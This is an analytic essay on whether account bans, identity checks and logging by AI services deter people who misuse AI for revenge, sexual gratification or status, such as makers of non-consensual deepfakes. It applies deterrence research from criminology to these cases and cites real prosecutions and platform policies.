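# Do account bans, identity checks and logging deter people who misuse AI for gratification or domination?

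## What the measures are and whom they are meant to deter

Companies that run AI services such as ChatGPT and Claude keep records of what their users do, suspend or ban accounts that break the rules, ask some users to prove who they are, and report a few to the police. These accountability measures act on the user, whereas refusals and output filters act on what the model produces. Some people misuse AI for money, and others for sexual gratification, revenge, power over someone or attention. Banning a fraudster may persuade him and others like him that the fraud isn't worth the trouble. It is much less clear whether bans also deter people who find the misuse itself rewarding.

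Two users of the same image generator might respond differently to a ban. One makes sexual deepfakes (synthetic or altered sexual images of real people, here always without their consent) and sells them. The other makes a single sexual deepfake of his former partner because she left him. The service detects and bans both. The seller can work out what a new account would cost, how long it would last and whether his sales would cover it, and he may conclude that some other business pays better. The second man has no sales to weigh against the risk. He may already have the image, and if he doesn't, he still wants to hurt one particular woman. But he may also have a job and a clean record, and the thought that a stranger at the company has read his requests may frighten him far more than it frightens the seller. Intuition alone doesn't settle which man the ban is more likely to stop.

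Real services attract both people who want money and people who want the content. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a network whose members altered the company's AI services and resold access to others, with instructions for making sexual images of celebrities. The resellers wanted money, and at least some of their customers presumably wanted the pictures. On Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, users can post a bounty, a reward for whoever produces the content they ask for. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) counted 323 bounties for deepfakes of real people. The study classed only 24 as not safe for work, but 289 were for images of women, and some requesters said that the person depicted was their spouse or themselves.

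### The measures in the order a user meets them

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) require users to register with accurate details, forbid them to share an account and make the account holder responsible for everything that happens under it. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover Claude, contain much the same clauses. Neither document generally requires proof of identity to sign up. Anthropic's help page *Identity verification on Claude* loosely describes when the company asks for proof: when a user wants certain capabilities, during routine "platform integrity checks", or for other safety and compliance reasons. The user needs an original passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. A contractor, Persona, keeps the images, and Anthropic can consult them, for instance to review an appeal. Such a check makes a would-be offender easier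 to find afterwards and can make it harder for him to open a second account after a ban.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) define misuse as a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm against the developer's wishes. They suggest that developers could vet people who want access to dangerous capabilities much as banks vet customers, by asking for government ID, checking lists of known terrorists and screening past queries. They are concerned with harm severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, so they did not have people such as vengeful former partners in mind.

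As the user works, automated systems check requests, uploads and answers. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers (models that sort content into permitted and suspect), reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known material. Other people can also report content. Anthropic reserves the right to use flagged conversations to improve detection and enforce its policies, even when the user has opted out of model training. Users cannot easily learn how likely these systems are to catch a given request. In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) read the terms of six services (Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Copilot, Le Chat and ChatGPT) as they stood in November 2025. All six mention automated filtering or detection, but none gives details of the methods.

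After an account is flagged, trained staff review it in context, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). They look at the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time, because automated systems can detect a signal without capturing what the person intended. The reviewers can dismiss the flag, refer the case for closer investigation or find a violation.

When someone triggers a filter on ChatGPT, the service typically shows a warning or blocks the answer. OpenAI bans accounts only "in a very limited set of circumstances", for egregious behaviour, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. The company says it weighs the severity of the violation and any earlier ones. When it bans someone, it may also close the person's other accounts and try to detect new ones. Anthropic can suspend or terminate access without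 notice, and a subscriber who loses access for breaking the terms gets no refund. Both companies hear appeals.

Pandit and colleagues found that all six services reserve the right to suspend and terminate accounts, but none specifies which violations lead to which outcome. Companies may have good reasons for keeping this vague, since a published list of penalties would help people stay just below the threshold for punishment. But it also means that people can't look up the penalty for an offence before committing it.

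The last step is a report to the authorities. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and it reports apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearinghouse for such reports. Anthropic reserves the right to report users to law enforcement "at our sole discretion". Neither company promises to report somebody who makes a sexual deepfake of an adult, so the former partner in the example can reasonably expect the company itself to do no more than close his account.

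### Expressive and instrumental misuse

Company rules prohibit acts, largely regardless of motive. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid harassment, non-consensual intimate content and deceptive use of a person's likeness without consent. A man who sells sexual deepfakes therefore breaks the same rule as one who makes a deepfake out of spite. The policies also forbid fraud, scams and spam, and anyone who breaks the rules may lose access or face "other penalties".

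Misuse is instrumental when it is a means to something else, usually money, and expressive when the person wants the gratification, revenge, domination, amusement or attention that the act itself brings. Criminologists have drawn this distinction between offences since William Chambliss did so in the 1960s. A rough test is whether the person would carry on if nobody paid. Expressive misuse includes four motives worth separating, mainly because they differ in who else has to know about the act.

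People who misuse AI for private gratification don't need an audience. If a man generates sexual images of a colleague and keeps them on his laptop, the colleague may never find out and so may never complain. If anyone notices, it will probably be the company that runs the service he used.

Someone who wants to harm a chosen target needs the victim, or the people around her, to see the result. Between December 2024 and June 2025, for example, James Strahler of Columbus, Ohio, sent at least six women harassing messages with real and AI-generated nude images, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, in *Columbus man pleads guilty to cyberstalking exes, creating AI-generated obscene material*. He also made a pornographic video showing one woman with her father and sent it to her co-workers. An offender like this can hardly stay hidden, because the victim will often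 guess who sent the messages.

People who seek status before an audience publish what they make. In May 2026 American prosecutors charged two men over AI-generated nude images and videos that reached a very large audience (Offenhartz, *They created AI nudes that got millions of views online*, 2026). One of them published at least 240 albums of female politicians, musicians and singers, according to the complaint, and the other's alleged targets included private women who had recently left high school (CP24, *Two men charged with creating AI-generated porn under new law targeting deepfakes*, 2026). These are allegations, and the reports don't establish the men's motives, which may have included money. Some sites have rewarded this sort of work with recognition. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) describes a "celebrity-creator leaderboard" that Civitai had before it banned deepfakes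 of real people.

People who seek notoriety through violence want to become known for an attack. They use an AI service at most to talk about the violence or plan it, and the attack itself happens elsewhere. Losing a chatbot account is minor compared with what they are already prepared to risk.

The same person often has more than one motive. Strahler demanded nude photographs from his victims' mothers, left sexual voicemails and posted more than 700 images to a website devoted to child sexual abuse, which suggests he wanted gratification, and perhaps an audience, as well as revenge. A seller may also enjoy making what he sells. The words "expressive" and "instrumental" therefore describe the motives for a particular piece of misuse rather than two separate groups of users.

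### Deterrence, incapacitation and displacement

Deterrence means that people hold back because they fear a sanction, so when misuse on a service falls after the company bans someone, deterrence is only one possible reason. Its strength depends on how certain, severe and swift the sanction is. General deterrence works on onlookers, such as a man who reads about a prosecution and deletes an app that undresses people in photographs. Specific deterrence works on people who have already been sanctioned, such as a user who gets one warning and doesn't try again.

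Incapacitation prevents misuse by taking away the means, whether or not the person fears punishment. 404 Media reported that Strahler was sentenced to 15 years in prison. He was the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act, a 2025 American law against publishing intimate images of people without their consent. While he is in prison, he cannot run another campaign like his last one. A ban incapacitates far less, because it removes one account and leaves the person free. Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms and more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone, so a ban from one service would have left him with many others.

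Displacement means that misuse moves elsewhere instead of stopping. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* reports that after Civitai banned deepfakes of real people, users moved about 5,000 deepfake models to Hugging Face, a larger platform for sharing AI models. These models are open-weight, which means that anyone can download the files and run them privately, with no account for a company to log or ban. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found more than 34,000 models on Civitai labelled as generating a celebrity, with almost 15 million downloads in total. Download counts don't show what people made or why, but they suggest that account bans reach only part of the activity.

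How much this matters depends partly on the user's skill. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and enforcing how people use AI models. Fifteen already have a basis in commercial technology, but Ansari judged them ready only where the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. Controls that depend on a platform, Ansari found, become less effective when people run models at home. Most people who want a sexual image of someone they know probably don't have much technical skill, which favours bans, though ready-made models reduce the skill they need.

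The shortest move a banned user can make is to another account on the same service, which evades the ban. In June 2025 OpenAI banned an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who, Canadian police allege, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, the following February (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). In a letter to the Canadian government, OpenAI's head of global policy, O’Leary (2026), wrote that an automated system had detected the account and staff had reviewed it, but they saw no credible and imminent planning and so did not tell the police. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but it discovered a second account only after Van Rootselaar's name became public. O’Leary doesn't say when that account was opened or what the motive for the attack was, so the case is evidence about the limits of detection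 and much weaker evidence about how a ban affects someone who seeks notoriety. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for contacting the police and says it would now refer the June 2025 account.

A ban can also prevent harm without deterring anyone. Suppose the vengeful former partner can't get a new account for a month and doesn't know how to run a model on his own computer. He makes no image during that month because he can't, though he is still as angry as ever and doesn't fear the consequences. If his anger has passed by the time he can try again, the ban has prevented the harm. An observer who saw only that he had stopped might mistake this for deterrence.

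### Two questions

Whether accountability measures reduce expressive misuse is a separate question from whether they reduce it less than they reduce instrumental misuse. Bans might, for example, cut revenge deepfakes by a third and fraud by two thirds, in which case they would be worth having even though they worked less well against revenge. They might also do almost nothing about either, if fraudsters and people seeking revenge both open new accounts within the hour. A company deciding whether to ban people at all needs an answer to the first question. The second matters more when it is deciding where to rely on bans and where to focus on stopping the model from producing the material.

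Nobody appears to have tested either question directly on users of AI services. In a proper test, researchers would need to know users' motives, assign sanctions to them at random, and track their misuse across other services and on their own computers. An AI company could vary its warnings and count violations on its own service, but it would not see what people did elsewhere, and its logs record what users ask for far more reliably than why.

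The available evidence is indirect. Criminologists have theories about which offenders a threat should deter, and they have studied how different kinds of offenders respond to punishment. Researchers have surveyed people who made sexual deepfakes about their reasons and the risk they thought they were taking. Researchers have also run experiments with warnings, suspensions and bans on online platforms, where the misconduct is usually posting content rather than generating it. Real-name laws and paid-only rules give some idea of what identity checks do, and before-and-after studies track where users go when a site shuts them out. AI companies also publish ban records and case reports, but these cover only the people they caught.

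## Theory: how motive could change the effect of a sanction

### Chambliss's typology and its critics

In *Types of Deviance and the Effectiveness of Legal Sanctions* (1967), William Chambliss argued that whether punishment deters depends on the kind of offence and the kind of offender. Part of his evidence came from a university in the American Midwest, where he found that many faculty members, especially the most frequent offenders, broke the parking rules less often after the penalties became heavier and more certain. Tittle and Logan (1973), in *Sanctions and Deviance*, describe this result alongside decades of research on the death penalty, most of which seemed to show no effect on murder.

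Chambliss combined the distinction between expressive and instrumental acts with another, between people with high and low commitment to crime as a way of life. Commitment here means roughly how far people have built their habits, identity and social circle around crime. He expected sanctions to work best against instrumental offences and worst against expressive ones at both levels of commitment. He classed most murderers as expressive offenders, with low commitment because they don't otherwise live by crime. He thought the law would do little to reduce most murders, most sexual offences, aggravated assault, drug use or heavy drinking, and he wanted other forms of control for them.

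This led him to accuse the legal system of reserving its harshest punishments for the people and crimes it is least able to deter, and its mildest for those it could deter best. Severe punishment may still be justified for crimes that are hard to deter, because a long sentence also keeps a murderer away from other people, and preventing a few killings may be worth more than preventing a lot of illegal parking. Similarly, OpenAI reports users to the police when they seem about to hurt somebody, which could stop an attack even if the prospect of a report deters hardly any attackers.

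Thomas and Williams, in *Deterrence of Crime*, revised the theory a few years later. They kept the distinction between expressive and instrumental acts but thought that Chambliss's idea of commitment applied to too few offenders. They looked instead at commitment to the particular act, meaning how strongly a person feels about it, how far he prefers it to the alternatives and how central it is to his idea of himself. A man with no criminal record may still be highly committed to using violence in certain situations, so they moved many murderers into the high-commitment group. They also changed the order of the predictions. The table gives their examples of each kind of offence, with an invented counterpart from AI misuse.

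| Kind of offence | Examples in the revised theory | Invented AI counterpart | Prediction in 1967 | Revised prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental, low commitment | Most white-collar crime, many amateur property offences | A student fakes one rental advertisement | Easier to deter | Easiest |
| Expressive, low commitment | Many statutory rapes | A man makes one sexual image of a colleague out of curiosity | Harder to deter | Second easiest |
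| Instrumental, high commitment | Professional crime | A man lives off selling sexual deepfakes | Easier to deter | Third easiest |
| Expressive, high commitment | Many murders and assaults | A man torments his former partner for months | Harder to deter | Hardest |

Under Chambliss's version, a sanction is more likely to stop the professional seller than the curious man. Thomas and Williams's version implies the opposite, even though the curious man's motive is expressive. Under both versions, the man who torments his former partner would be hard to deter.

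Thomas and Williams had no data on commitment, so they tested only whether expressive crimes are harder to deter. They asked 100 students and some of their colleagues to judge how expressive six crimes were, from homicide to burglary, and checked the answers against earlier literature. They then compared this ranking with four studies of how closely each crime's rate was related to the certainty of imprisonment. In three of the studies, more expressive crimes tended to be less deterrable, with rank correlations of −0.76, −0.64 and −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite rankings. The fourth study gave −0.04, which is practically no relationship.

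This support is weak because, with six crimes, a correlation has to reach about −0.89 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and none of these did. The more expressive crimes were also mostly the violent ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of motive from that of seriousness.

The revised definition of commitment also has a problem. If a person counts as committed because he strongly prefers the act to anything else he could do, the definition largely implies that he will be hard to deter. The theory makes a real prediction only if researchers can measure his commitment before they know whether he stopped.

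### When an offence is worth the risk

Most theories of deterrence use rational choice to explain how a threat changes one person's decision, which neither typology explains. Griffith University's *Classical Theories of Criminology*, a textbook chapter, traces the idea to Jeremy Bentham and gives the example of someone considering online fraud. The person weighs the money and the anonymity of the internet against the chance that investigators will trace them, the legal penalties and the damage to their reputation, and goes ahead if the benefits seem greater.

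In symbols, a person acts if

B > p × L

where B is the benefit of the act, L is the loss that the sanction would cause and p is the chance that the sanction will follow. For a user of an AI service,

p = chance of detection × chance of attribution × chance of sanction.

Detection means that the service notices the act, and attribution means that it connects the act to a user it can act against. The last term is the chance that it then imposes the penalty. Geerken and Gove (1975), in *Deterrence*, describe a similar chain for criminal law. In their account, a threat works when it convinces potential offenders that the authorities will probably notice the crime and probably punish them for it, and that the punishment will outweigh the gain.

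Suppose, using invented figures, that a service detects 40 per cent of requests for sexual deepfakes, traces half of those to a user and bans the user in 90 per cent of the traced cases. Then p = 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18, so each request carries an 18 per cent chance of a ban. Because the three probabilities multiply, raising one that is already high adds little. Banning every identified user would raise p only to 0.20, whereas an identity check that raised the chance of tracing a detected request from 0.5 to 0.9 would raise p to about 0.32.

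The loss from a ban, L, is roughly what it costs the user to regain what he had. He can open another account on the same service or move to another tool, and he will presumably choose the cheaper option, so L is the smaller of the two costs. If a replacement account costs $30 in money and trouble, and moving elsewhere costs more, the expected cost of each act is 0.18 × $30 = $5.40. If the company raises the cost of a replacement account to $1,000, the expected cost rises to $180, but only if moving elsewhere costs at least as much. If a comparable tool costs $50 to set up, L is $50 and the expected cost is $9, and stricter checks by the company won't raise it further.

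A man who sells sexual deepfakes might make $4 on each after all expenses except accounts. If an account costs $30 and he makes five or six images before each ban, he earns about $22 per account, which doesn't cover its price. He loses an average of $1.40 an image, so if he thinks only about money, he gives up. A seller who makes $10 an image would carry on and treat bans as a running cost until replacement accounts became much more expensive.

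A reward that isn't money can be large or small. Suppose a man wants an image of one particular woman and would pay $300 for the satisfaction. An expected cost of $5.40 wouldn't deter him, and neither would $180. Another man might be only mildly curious and value the image at $3, in which case even the cheap account would deter him.

The chance of being caught at least once also rises with the number of acts. Geerken and Gove point out that a burglar who runs a 1 per cent risk each time has a 63 per cent chance of being caught at least once in 100 burglaries. With the invented figures above, and treating each act as a separate gamble, someone who makes ten images has an 86 per cent chance of at least one ban, compared with 18 per cent for someone who makes a single image. If the person who makes a single image never wants to use the service again, they don't need a replacement account, so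 a ban does them practically no harm. This is a reason to expect bans to work less well against a single act of revenge than against a business.

### Where motive enters the calculation

Williams and Hawkins note in *Perceptual Research on General Deterrence* that theories of this kind treat the offender as a rational calculator. Motive can change the result of his calculation without making him irrational, most simply by changing the size of B.

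B depends on how much better the act is than the person's best alternative. A fraudster can get money in other ways, so even a profitable fraud may have only a small advantage over the next scheme or an ordinary job. A man who wants to hurt his former partner has no lawful substitute. This difference is probably the best argument for Chambliss's prediction, but having a substitute isn't quite the same as having an instrumental motive. A father who fakes an image of his wife to win custody of their children has an instrumental motive, yet he may see few other ways to win. A man who makes sexual images of strangers for private enjoyment could watch lawful pornography instead, and if he likes that nearly as much, he has little reason to take a risk.

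Motive can also change how likely a sanction seems. According to Tyler (2024), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, the risk of punishment people perceive often differs greatly from the actual risk, and the perceived risk has more influence on what they do. Anger or sexual arousal may temporarily lower that estimate or stop a person from considering the risk at all. If a furious man acts as though the chance of a ban were 2 per cent instead of 18, his perceived expected cost of losing the $1,000 account is $20 instead of $180.

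Experience also changes how people estimate the risk, and it may make those who offend for money bolder than those who offend for gratification or domination. Geerken and Gove argued that the public learns about crime largely from news and entertainment, which focus on cases that end in arrest, so people with no experience of crime tend to overestimate the risk. Offenders learn from experience how often crimes go unpunished. They also draw narrower lessons from other people's punishment. When a court convicts an armed robber, a child may conclude that crime doesn't pay, while another armed robber may conclude only that banks are too dangerous. Similarly, a novice who reads about a prosecution over sexual deepfakes may imagine that companies watch everybody, while an experienced seller may look for the mistake that got the offender caught.

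The penalty also comes later than the reward. An image generator produces a picture within moments, but a reviewer may not look at the account until much later. Geerken and Gove expected people who think about careers and families to care more about distant consequences than people who take each act as it comes, although they remark that delay should make no difference on a purely rational view. If w, between 0 and 1, is the weight a person gives a delayed penalty, he acts if B > w × p × L. If an angry or aroused user gives a later ban a tenth of the weight he would give an immediate loss, the expected cost of $180 falls to $18. A warning that appears while he is typing is not discounted for delay, so a mild but immediate measure might deter him more than a severe one that comes days later.

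Finally, some people want others to know what they did. Let R be what a person gains if the sanction identifies him. He then acts if B > p × (L − R). When R is greater than L, the right-hand side is negative, and better detection makes the act more attractive. Tittle and Logan suggested that acts of rebellion, or acts meant to create a martyr or confirm a deviant identity, might be harder to deter for reasons like this. They also thought that some people might enjoy some risk, until punishment was nearly certain.

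The effect of a sanction depends on who learns the person's identity. Someone who posts sexual deepfakes under a username may enjoy being famous among his followers but dread his employer finding out that he posts them. If a company closes his account and tells him by private email, he gets neither fame nor exposure unless he publishes the email himself.

### Why expressive offenders might be easier to deter

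Someone can want revenge badly and still take care to avoid the police. To make a sexual deepfake, he has to find photographs, choose a tool and perhaps try several times to get past its refusals, and he can change his mind at any step. Geerken and Gove doubted that "spontaneous" crimes of passion exist. They added that if such crimes do exist, deterrence was never meant to prevent them, because the offender isn't considering whether to act.

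Acting from an expressive motive is also different from acting on impulse. A person who wants to become notorious for an attack may plan it for months, while someone short of money may send a fraudulent message on impulse. If impulsive people are hard to deter, that applies to the fraudster but not to the attacker, who may be hard to deter for other reasons.

Casual offenders may have more to lose than committed ones. Geerken and Gove predicted that threats would work better on people who have invested more in society and get more from it, partly because they would lose more if disgraced. A teacher who makes a sexual image of a colleague risks his job, marriage and friends. A man who already sells such images for a living may have little reputation left to protect, and his friends may be in the same trade. The teacher could therefore lose far more than an account, and the fear of that loss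 could outweigh a strong desire even when discovery is unlikely.

Ignorance may also help deter him. Tittle and Logan suggested that middle-class people may commit less ordinary crime partly because they greatly overestimate their chance of arrest and the harshness of the punishment. Since AI companies are vague about detection and penalties, an inexperienced user may imagine something worse than the truth. That could deter a first offence quite well, but the effect may not last if he offends and nothing happens.

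This argument is weaker for bans. The teacher fears that people he knows will find out, but they don't learn about it from a ban. He does learn that the company has noticed, and he may worry about what it will do next. How much he worries depends on whether he thinks it would ever inform the police, the victim or his employer. If he comes to believe that it only closes accounts, he will no longer expect most of the losses he feared.

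### When a sanction provokes defiance

The American criminologist Lawrence Sherman proposed in 1993 that a sanction can provoke further offending even among people who do not welcome being identified. Under his defiance theory, this happens when the offender thinks the sanction unfair, has weak ties to whoever imposes it, feels that it condemns him as a person, and refuses to accept the shame. A sanction can seem unfair because it is undeserved or arbitrary, or because the people imposing it treat him with disrespect. Sherman expected a sanction to deter an offender who accepts it as fair and cares what the people imposing it think of him.

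Bans from AI services easily meet some of the conditions for defiance. Most users have no real tie to the company, and a user who loses his account without notice may not understand why. A user who already believes that a former partner has wronged him may take the ban as one more injury, and if he suspects that she reported him, he may retaliate against her. Tittle and Logan had similarly suggested two decades earlier that offences arising from a sense of injustice might be harder to deter than attempts to exploit other people.

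They also described an experiment in which interviewers reminded some American taxpayers of the penalties for dishonesty and others of their moral obligations. Both groups reported more income than people who received neither reminder, and the moral appeal worked better than the threat. But about a third of those threatened apparently tried to recover the extra tax by claiming larger deductions. They may have been acting out of thrift rather than resentment, so this isn't clear evidence of defiance. It does suggest that people can obey a rule where they feel watched and recoup the loss elsewhere.

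Defiance also requires the sanction to hurt. Someone who can replace his account in five minutes has little reason to feel humiliated by losing it, and he may carry on as before. Defiance is most likely among people who depended on the service or felt publicly accused. Companies could reduce this risk by explaining what the user did and hearing appeals, though a man who believes he was entitled to his revenge may think any penalty unfair.

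### What the theory predicts for each expressive motive

People who misuse AI for private gratification should fear exposure more than the loss of an account, because many of them can find a substitute and they gain nothing when others learn what they did. Arousal may make them careless during a session, but they can consider the risk calmly between sessions. A credible warning that someone at the company may review their requests and could identify them might therefore deter occasional users. More determined users might instead move to a model on their own computers, where the chance of detection is close to zero. Better detection on commercial services would mainly displace them. A ban with no prospect of exposure should have less effect on either group, except on people who can't easily find another tool.

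Revenge is harder to deter while the anger lasts. B is large and depends on harming one particular victim, the offender gives little weight to later costs, and a single image may satisfy him before the service reacts. He may want the woman to know that he made it, particularly if he aims to dominate her, but he may not want the police to know. A threat of prosecution could therefore still deter him, especially if he has a job and a family. A ban is a weaker threat, and if he thinks she caused it he may become more dangerous to her. He can also move to another AI tool or harm her without AI, for example by sending real photographs, spreading rumours or following her home. A ban may still help if it delays him until his anger passes.

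Someone who misuses AI to gain status with an audience ought to be easier to deter. In some ways he resembles a business, because he has to keep producing, and his chance of at least one sanction grows with every image. Losing the account where his followers know him would also destroy a reputation that may have taken years to build and that $30 won't replace. But that account is often on the site where he publishes, and he may be just another subscriber to the AI service that makes the images. A ban from that service would then do him little harm. Exposure under his legal name might hurt him a great deal, unless his audience admires him for defying the rules. For someone with such an audience, a mild sanction could be the worst choice, because it would give him something to boast about without doing him much harm.

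The theory predicts that a ban would barely deter someone seeking notoriety through violence, because L is trivial to him. Being identified after the attack is part of his reward. But if he is identified beforehand, a report to the police might prevent the attack by leading to his arrest, even though the prospect of punishment doesn't trouble him. However, if he knows that the company reports threats, he may not tell the chatbot his plans, and the company would lose its chance to notice him.

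## Studies of offenders: who responds to the threat of punishment

Criminologists have tested several of these predictions on drunk drivers, burglars, violent partners and sexual offenders. They mostly studied arrest and prison, which are much harsher than losing an account, so their numbers don't transfer directly to AI services. But their work gives some idea of whether threats deter people who offend out of anger or desire, and which part of a threat deters them.

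### Being caught matters more than the penalty

Making an already serious penalty harsher adds little deterrence. Nagin (2017), in a review also called *Deterrence*, singles out five studies of imprisonment as convincing, and three of them found no effect. In Richmond, Virginia, prosecutors sought much longer sentences for people with felony records who committed gun crimes, but this had no apparent deterrent effect on homicide. In Florida, offending barely changed when people turned 18 and became liable to adult punishment. Young American men in a third study did notice this change, raising their estimate of the chance of going to jail for stealing a car by an average of 5.2 percentage points when they reached the age of majority, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed less crime.

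The other two studies did find deterrence. Californians with two serious convictions, who faced at least 25 years in prison for a third, had arrest rates about 20 per cent lower than similar people with only one. In a randomised trial of ways to collect unpaid court fines, the imminent threat of even a short jail term persuaded many people to pay. The researchers called this "the miracle of the cells", and Nagin remarks that they didn't call it the miracle of certainty. A sanction has to be unpleasant as well as certain. A ban isn't unpleasant if the user can replace the account in five minutes, however reliably the company imposes it.

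The main evidence that certainty deters crime comes from policing. Durlauf and Nagin report that studies consistently associate a greater police presence with less crime, presumably because potential offenders expect to be caught. Nagin has since concluded that the certainty of being caught deters people, not the certainty of the punishment that follows. An arrested man may lose his job or his family's respect before any verdict.

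Nagin points out that detection, attribution and punishment each have their own unpleasant consequences for the offender, so equal increases in the chance of each may deter differently. In the simple model above, those increases have the same effect. If a user mainly fears being identified, a company may deter him more by identifying more offenders than by banning a larger share of those it has already identified.

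Surveys also suggest that people care a great deal about the reactions of others. Early surveys repeatedly found that people who thought arrest more likely reported less crime, but they rarely found the same for people who expected harsher legal penalties. Williams and Hawkins note an exception in Charles Tittle's 1980 work, which found that severity did matter when the sanction was informal. Later researchers followed the same students over time. In one study, the disapproval that students expected from people close to them predicted how much they later offended, while the perceived chance of arrest no longer had a significant effect once the researchers controlled for that disapproval. Williams and Hawkins object that the two may not be separate, since people may expect their friends to disapprove partly because they know that the act could get them arrested.

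All these effects are modest. Tyler cites a study in which differences in perceived risk explained about 5 per cent of the variation in drug use, and an estimate that a risk below roughly 30 per cent has little or no influence. If users knew that 18 per cent of prohibited requests led to a ban, as in the invented example above, the threat might hardly affect their decision to make one request. They may well overestimate the risk at first, but they can correct this with experience. Tyler also reports that when the authorities publicised a crackdown on drunk driving, offences fell, then returned to their earlier level as drivers learned that the police still caught few people.

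### Are some people impossible to deter?

A threat can only change the behaviour of somebody who is tempted to offend and willing to reconsider. In *Identifying "Deterrable" Offenders*, Pogarsky (2002) asked 412 university students to imagine that they had been drinking and had to decide whether to drive home. He classed 62 per cent as deterrable. The other 38 per cent seemed unresponsive to the threat of punishment. Some would obey the law anyway, and others, whom he called "incorrigible", would probably drive whatever the risk. The incorrigible group had driven drunk most often in the past.

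This is weaker evidence that the worst offenders ignore threats than it appears, because the result follows partly from the definitions. Pogarsky sorted the students by whether their answers changed when the scenario ruled out any chance of being caught, so it is unsurprising that those whose answers didn't change also paid little attention to differences in risk. The revised theory of commitment has a similar problem.

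The label also does not seem to describe a lasting trait. In *Examining the stability and predictors of deterrability across multiple offense types*, Bouffard, Exum and Niebuhr (2018) applied Pogarsky's method to 428 convicted felons, giving each one scenarios about drunk driving, aggravated assault and robbing a business. The same prisoner often fell into different groups for different crimes. Similarly, a man who would torment his former partner whatever the threatened punishment might abandon a fraud as soon as it looked risky.

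*Does the Perceived Risk of Punishment Deter Criminally Prone Individuals?* (Wright, Caspi and colleagues, 2004) draws on better data, from a study that has followed about 1,000 people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. Parents, teachers and observers rated the participants' self-control in childhood and adolescence. At 18 and 21, the participants estimated how often they would get caught if they committed a crime such as shoplifting or burglary on ten different days. At 26, they reported which of 48 kinds of crime they had committed in the past year.

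People who expected to get caught committed fewer kinds of crime, and the difference was largest among those most inclined to offend. For participants with very low self-control, an increase of one standard deviation in perceived risk (a typical difference between one participant and the average) went with 0.87 fewer kinds of crime. For those with very high self-control, the figure was 0.13, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Grouping participants by how criminal they considered themselves showed the same pattern. In the quarter who rated themselves most criminal, those who saw the least risk had committed 7.5 kinds of crime on average, and those who saw the most had committed 3.9. In the quarter who rated themselves least criminal, the average stayed just above one at every level of perceived risk.

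Wright and colleagues compare the threat of punishment to the price of meat in a restaurant. A lower price may persuade some diners to order beef, but it won't persuade the vegetarians. If most users of an image generator don't want to make a sexual deepfake, a survey of all users could find that bans make almost no difference, even if bans deter many of the users who are tempted.

These results call for caution because the researchers observed people's beliefs about risk rather than assigning them, and didn't measure the rewards people expected from crime. Their 48 offences also mixed theft and fraud with assault and drug use, so the results don't compare motives. By contrast, in an earlier study of sexual assault that they discuss, informal sanctions had more influence on what students with high self-control said they would do than on what students with low self-control said they would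 do.

People who steal for money don't always weigh the risks either. Wright and colleagues cite interviews with burglars in St Louis, about two thirds of whom avoided thinking about getting caught. They also cite interviews with 113 Californian robbers, more than half of whom said they hadn't planned their last crime at all. Yet persistent thieves tried to choose safer targets, and some eventually stopped stealing because they were afraid of going back to prison.

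Tyler nevertheless writes that deterrence works for economically motivated crimes such as burglary, but not for expressive crimes or those committed in the heat of the moment. This is close to Chambliss's prediction, but Tyler cites no particular study for it, and the burglars in St Louis don't fit it well. Tittle's results also count somewhat against it, since Williams and Hawkins report that in his data the perceived chance of punishment made more difference for crimes that people had a strong incentive to commit. Tyler's claim about terrorism is better supported. He cites research suggesting that people usually aren't drawn to it or kept from it by what they stand to gain or lose, which fits the view that bans will do little to deter people who seek notoriety through violence.

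### What arousal and anger do to the calculation

Sexual arousal could weaken a threat by making punishment seem less likely, or by making a person care less about it. In *Effect of Sexual Arousal on Expectations of Sexual Forcefulness* (1997), Loewenstein, Nagin and Paternoster tested which. They randomly divided 80 male students at the University of Maryland into three groups, all of which read a scenario about date rape. One group had just looked at sexually arousing material, another had just looked at neutral material, and the third had looked at the arousing material the day before. Arousal made the men expect to behave more aggressively, but changes in the good and bad consequences they perceived didn't account for the increase.

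The men seem to have become more aggressive because they gave the same consequences less weight, not because they thought they would get away with it, although a small change in perceived risk could easily have gone unnoticed in a sample of 80. If arousal affects people who make sexual deepfakes in the same way, convincing them that the service catches more offenders will help less than the simple model implies, at least during a session.

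For *The Heat of the Moment*, Ariely and Loewenstein (2006) gave laptops to 35 male students at Berkeley. Eleven answered questions about sex only in their ordinary state. The other 24 answered them both in that state and, on a different day, while masturbating. When aroused, they found a wide range of sexual activities more appealing, and were more willing to take sexual risks and to do morally questionable things to obtain sex. They also tended to be more short-sighted and more willing to gamble in hypothetical choices about money.

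Twelve of the men answered the questions while calm, then while aroused, then while calm again at least a day later. Their two sets of calm answers did not differ, so answering while aroused hadn't taught them to expect the change. A man who calmly decides that a deepfake of his colleague isn't worth the risk may mean it and still be wrong about what he will do when aroused.

In *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, Imhoff and Schmidt had doubts about this experiment. The men apparently took the laptops home, so nobody supervised them. The aroused men also had a harder task, because they had to switch between photographs, questions and a scale for reporting their arousal. Some of them may have clicked more or less at random. The aroused men's average answer was close to the midpoint of the answer scale, where random clicking would put it.

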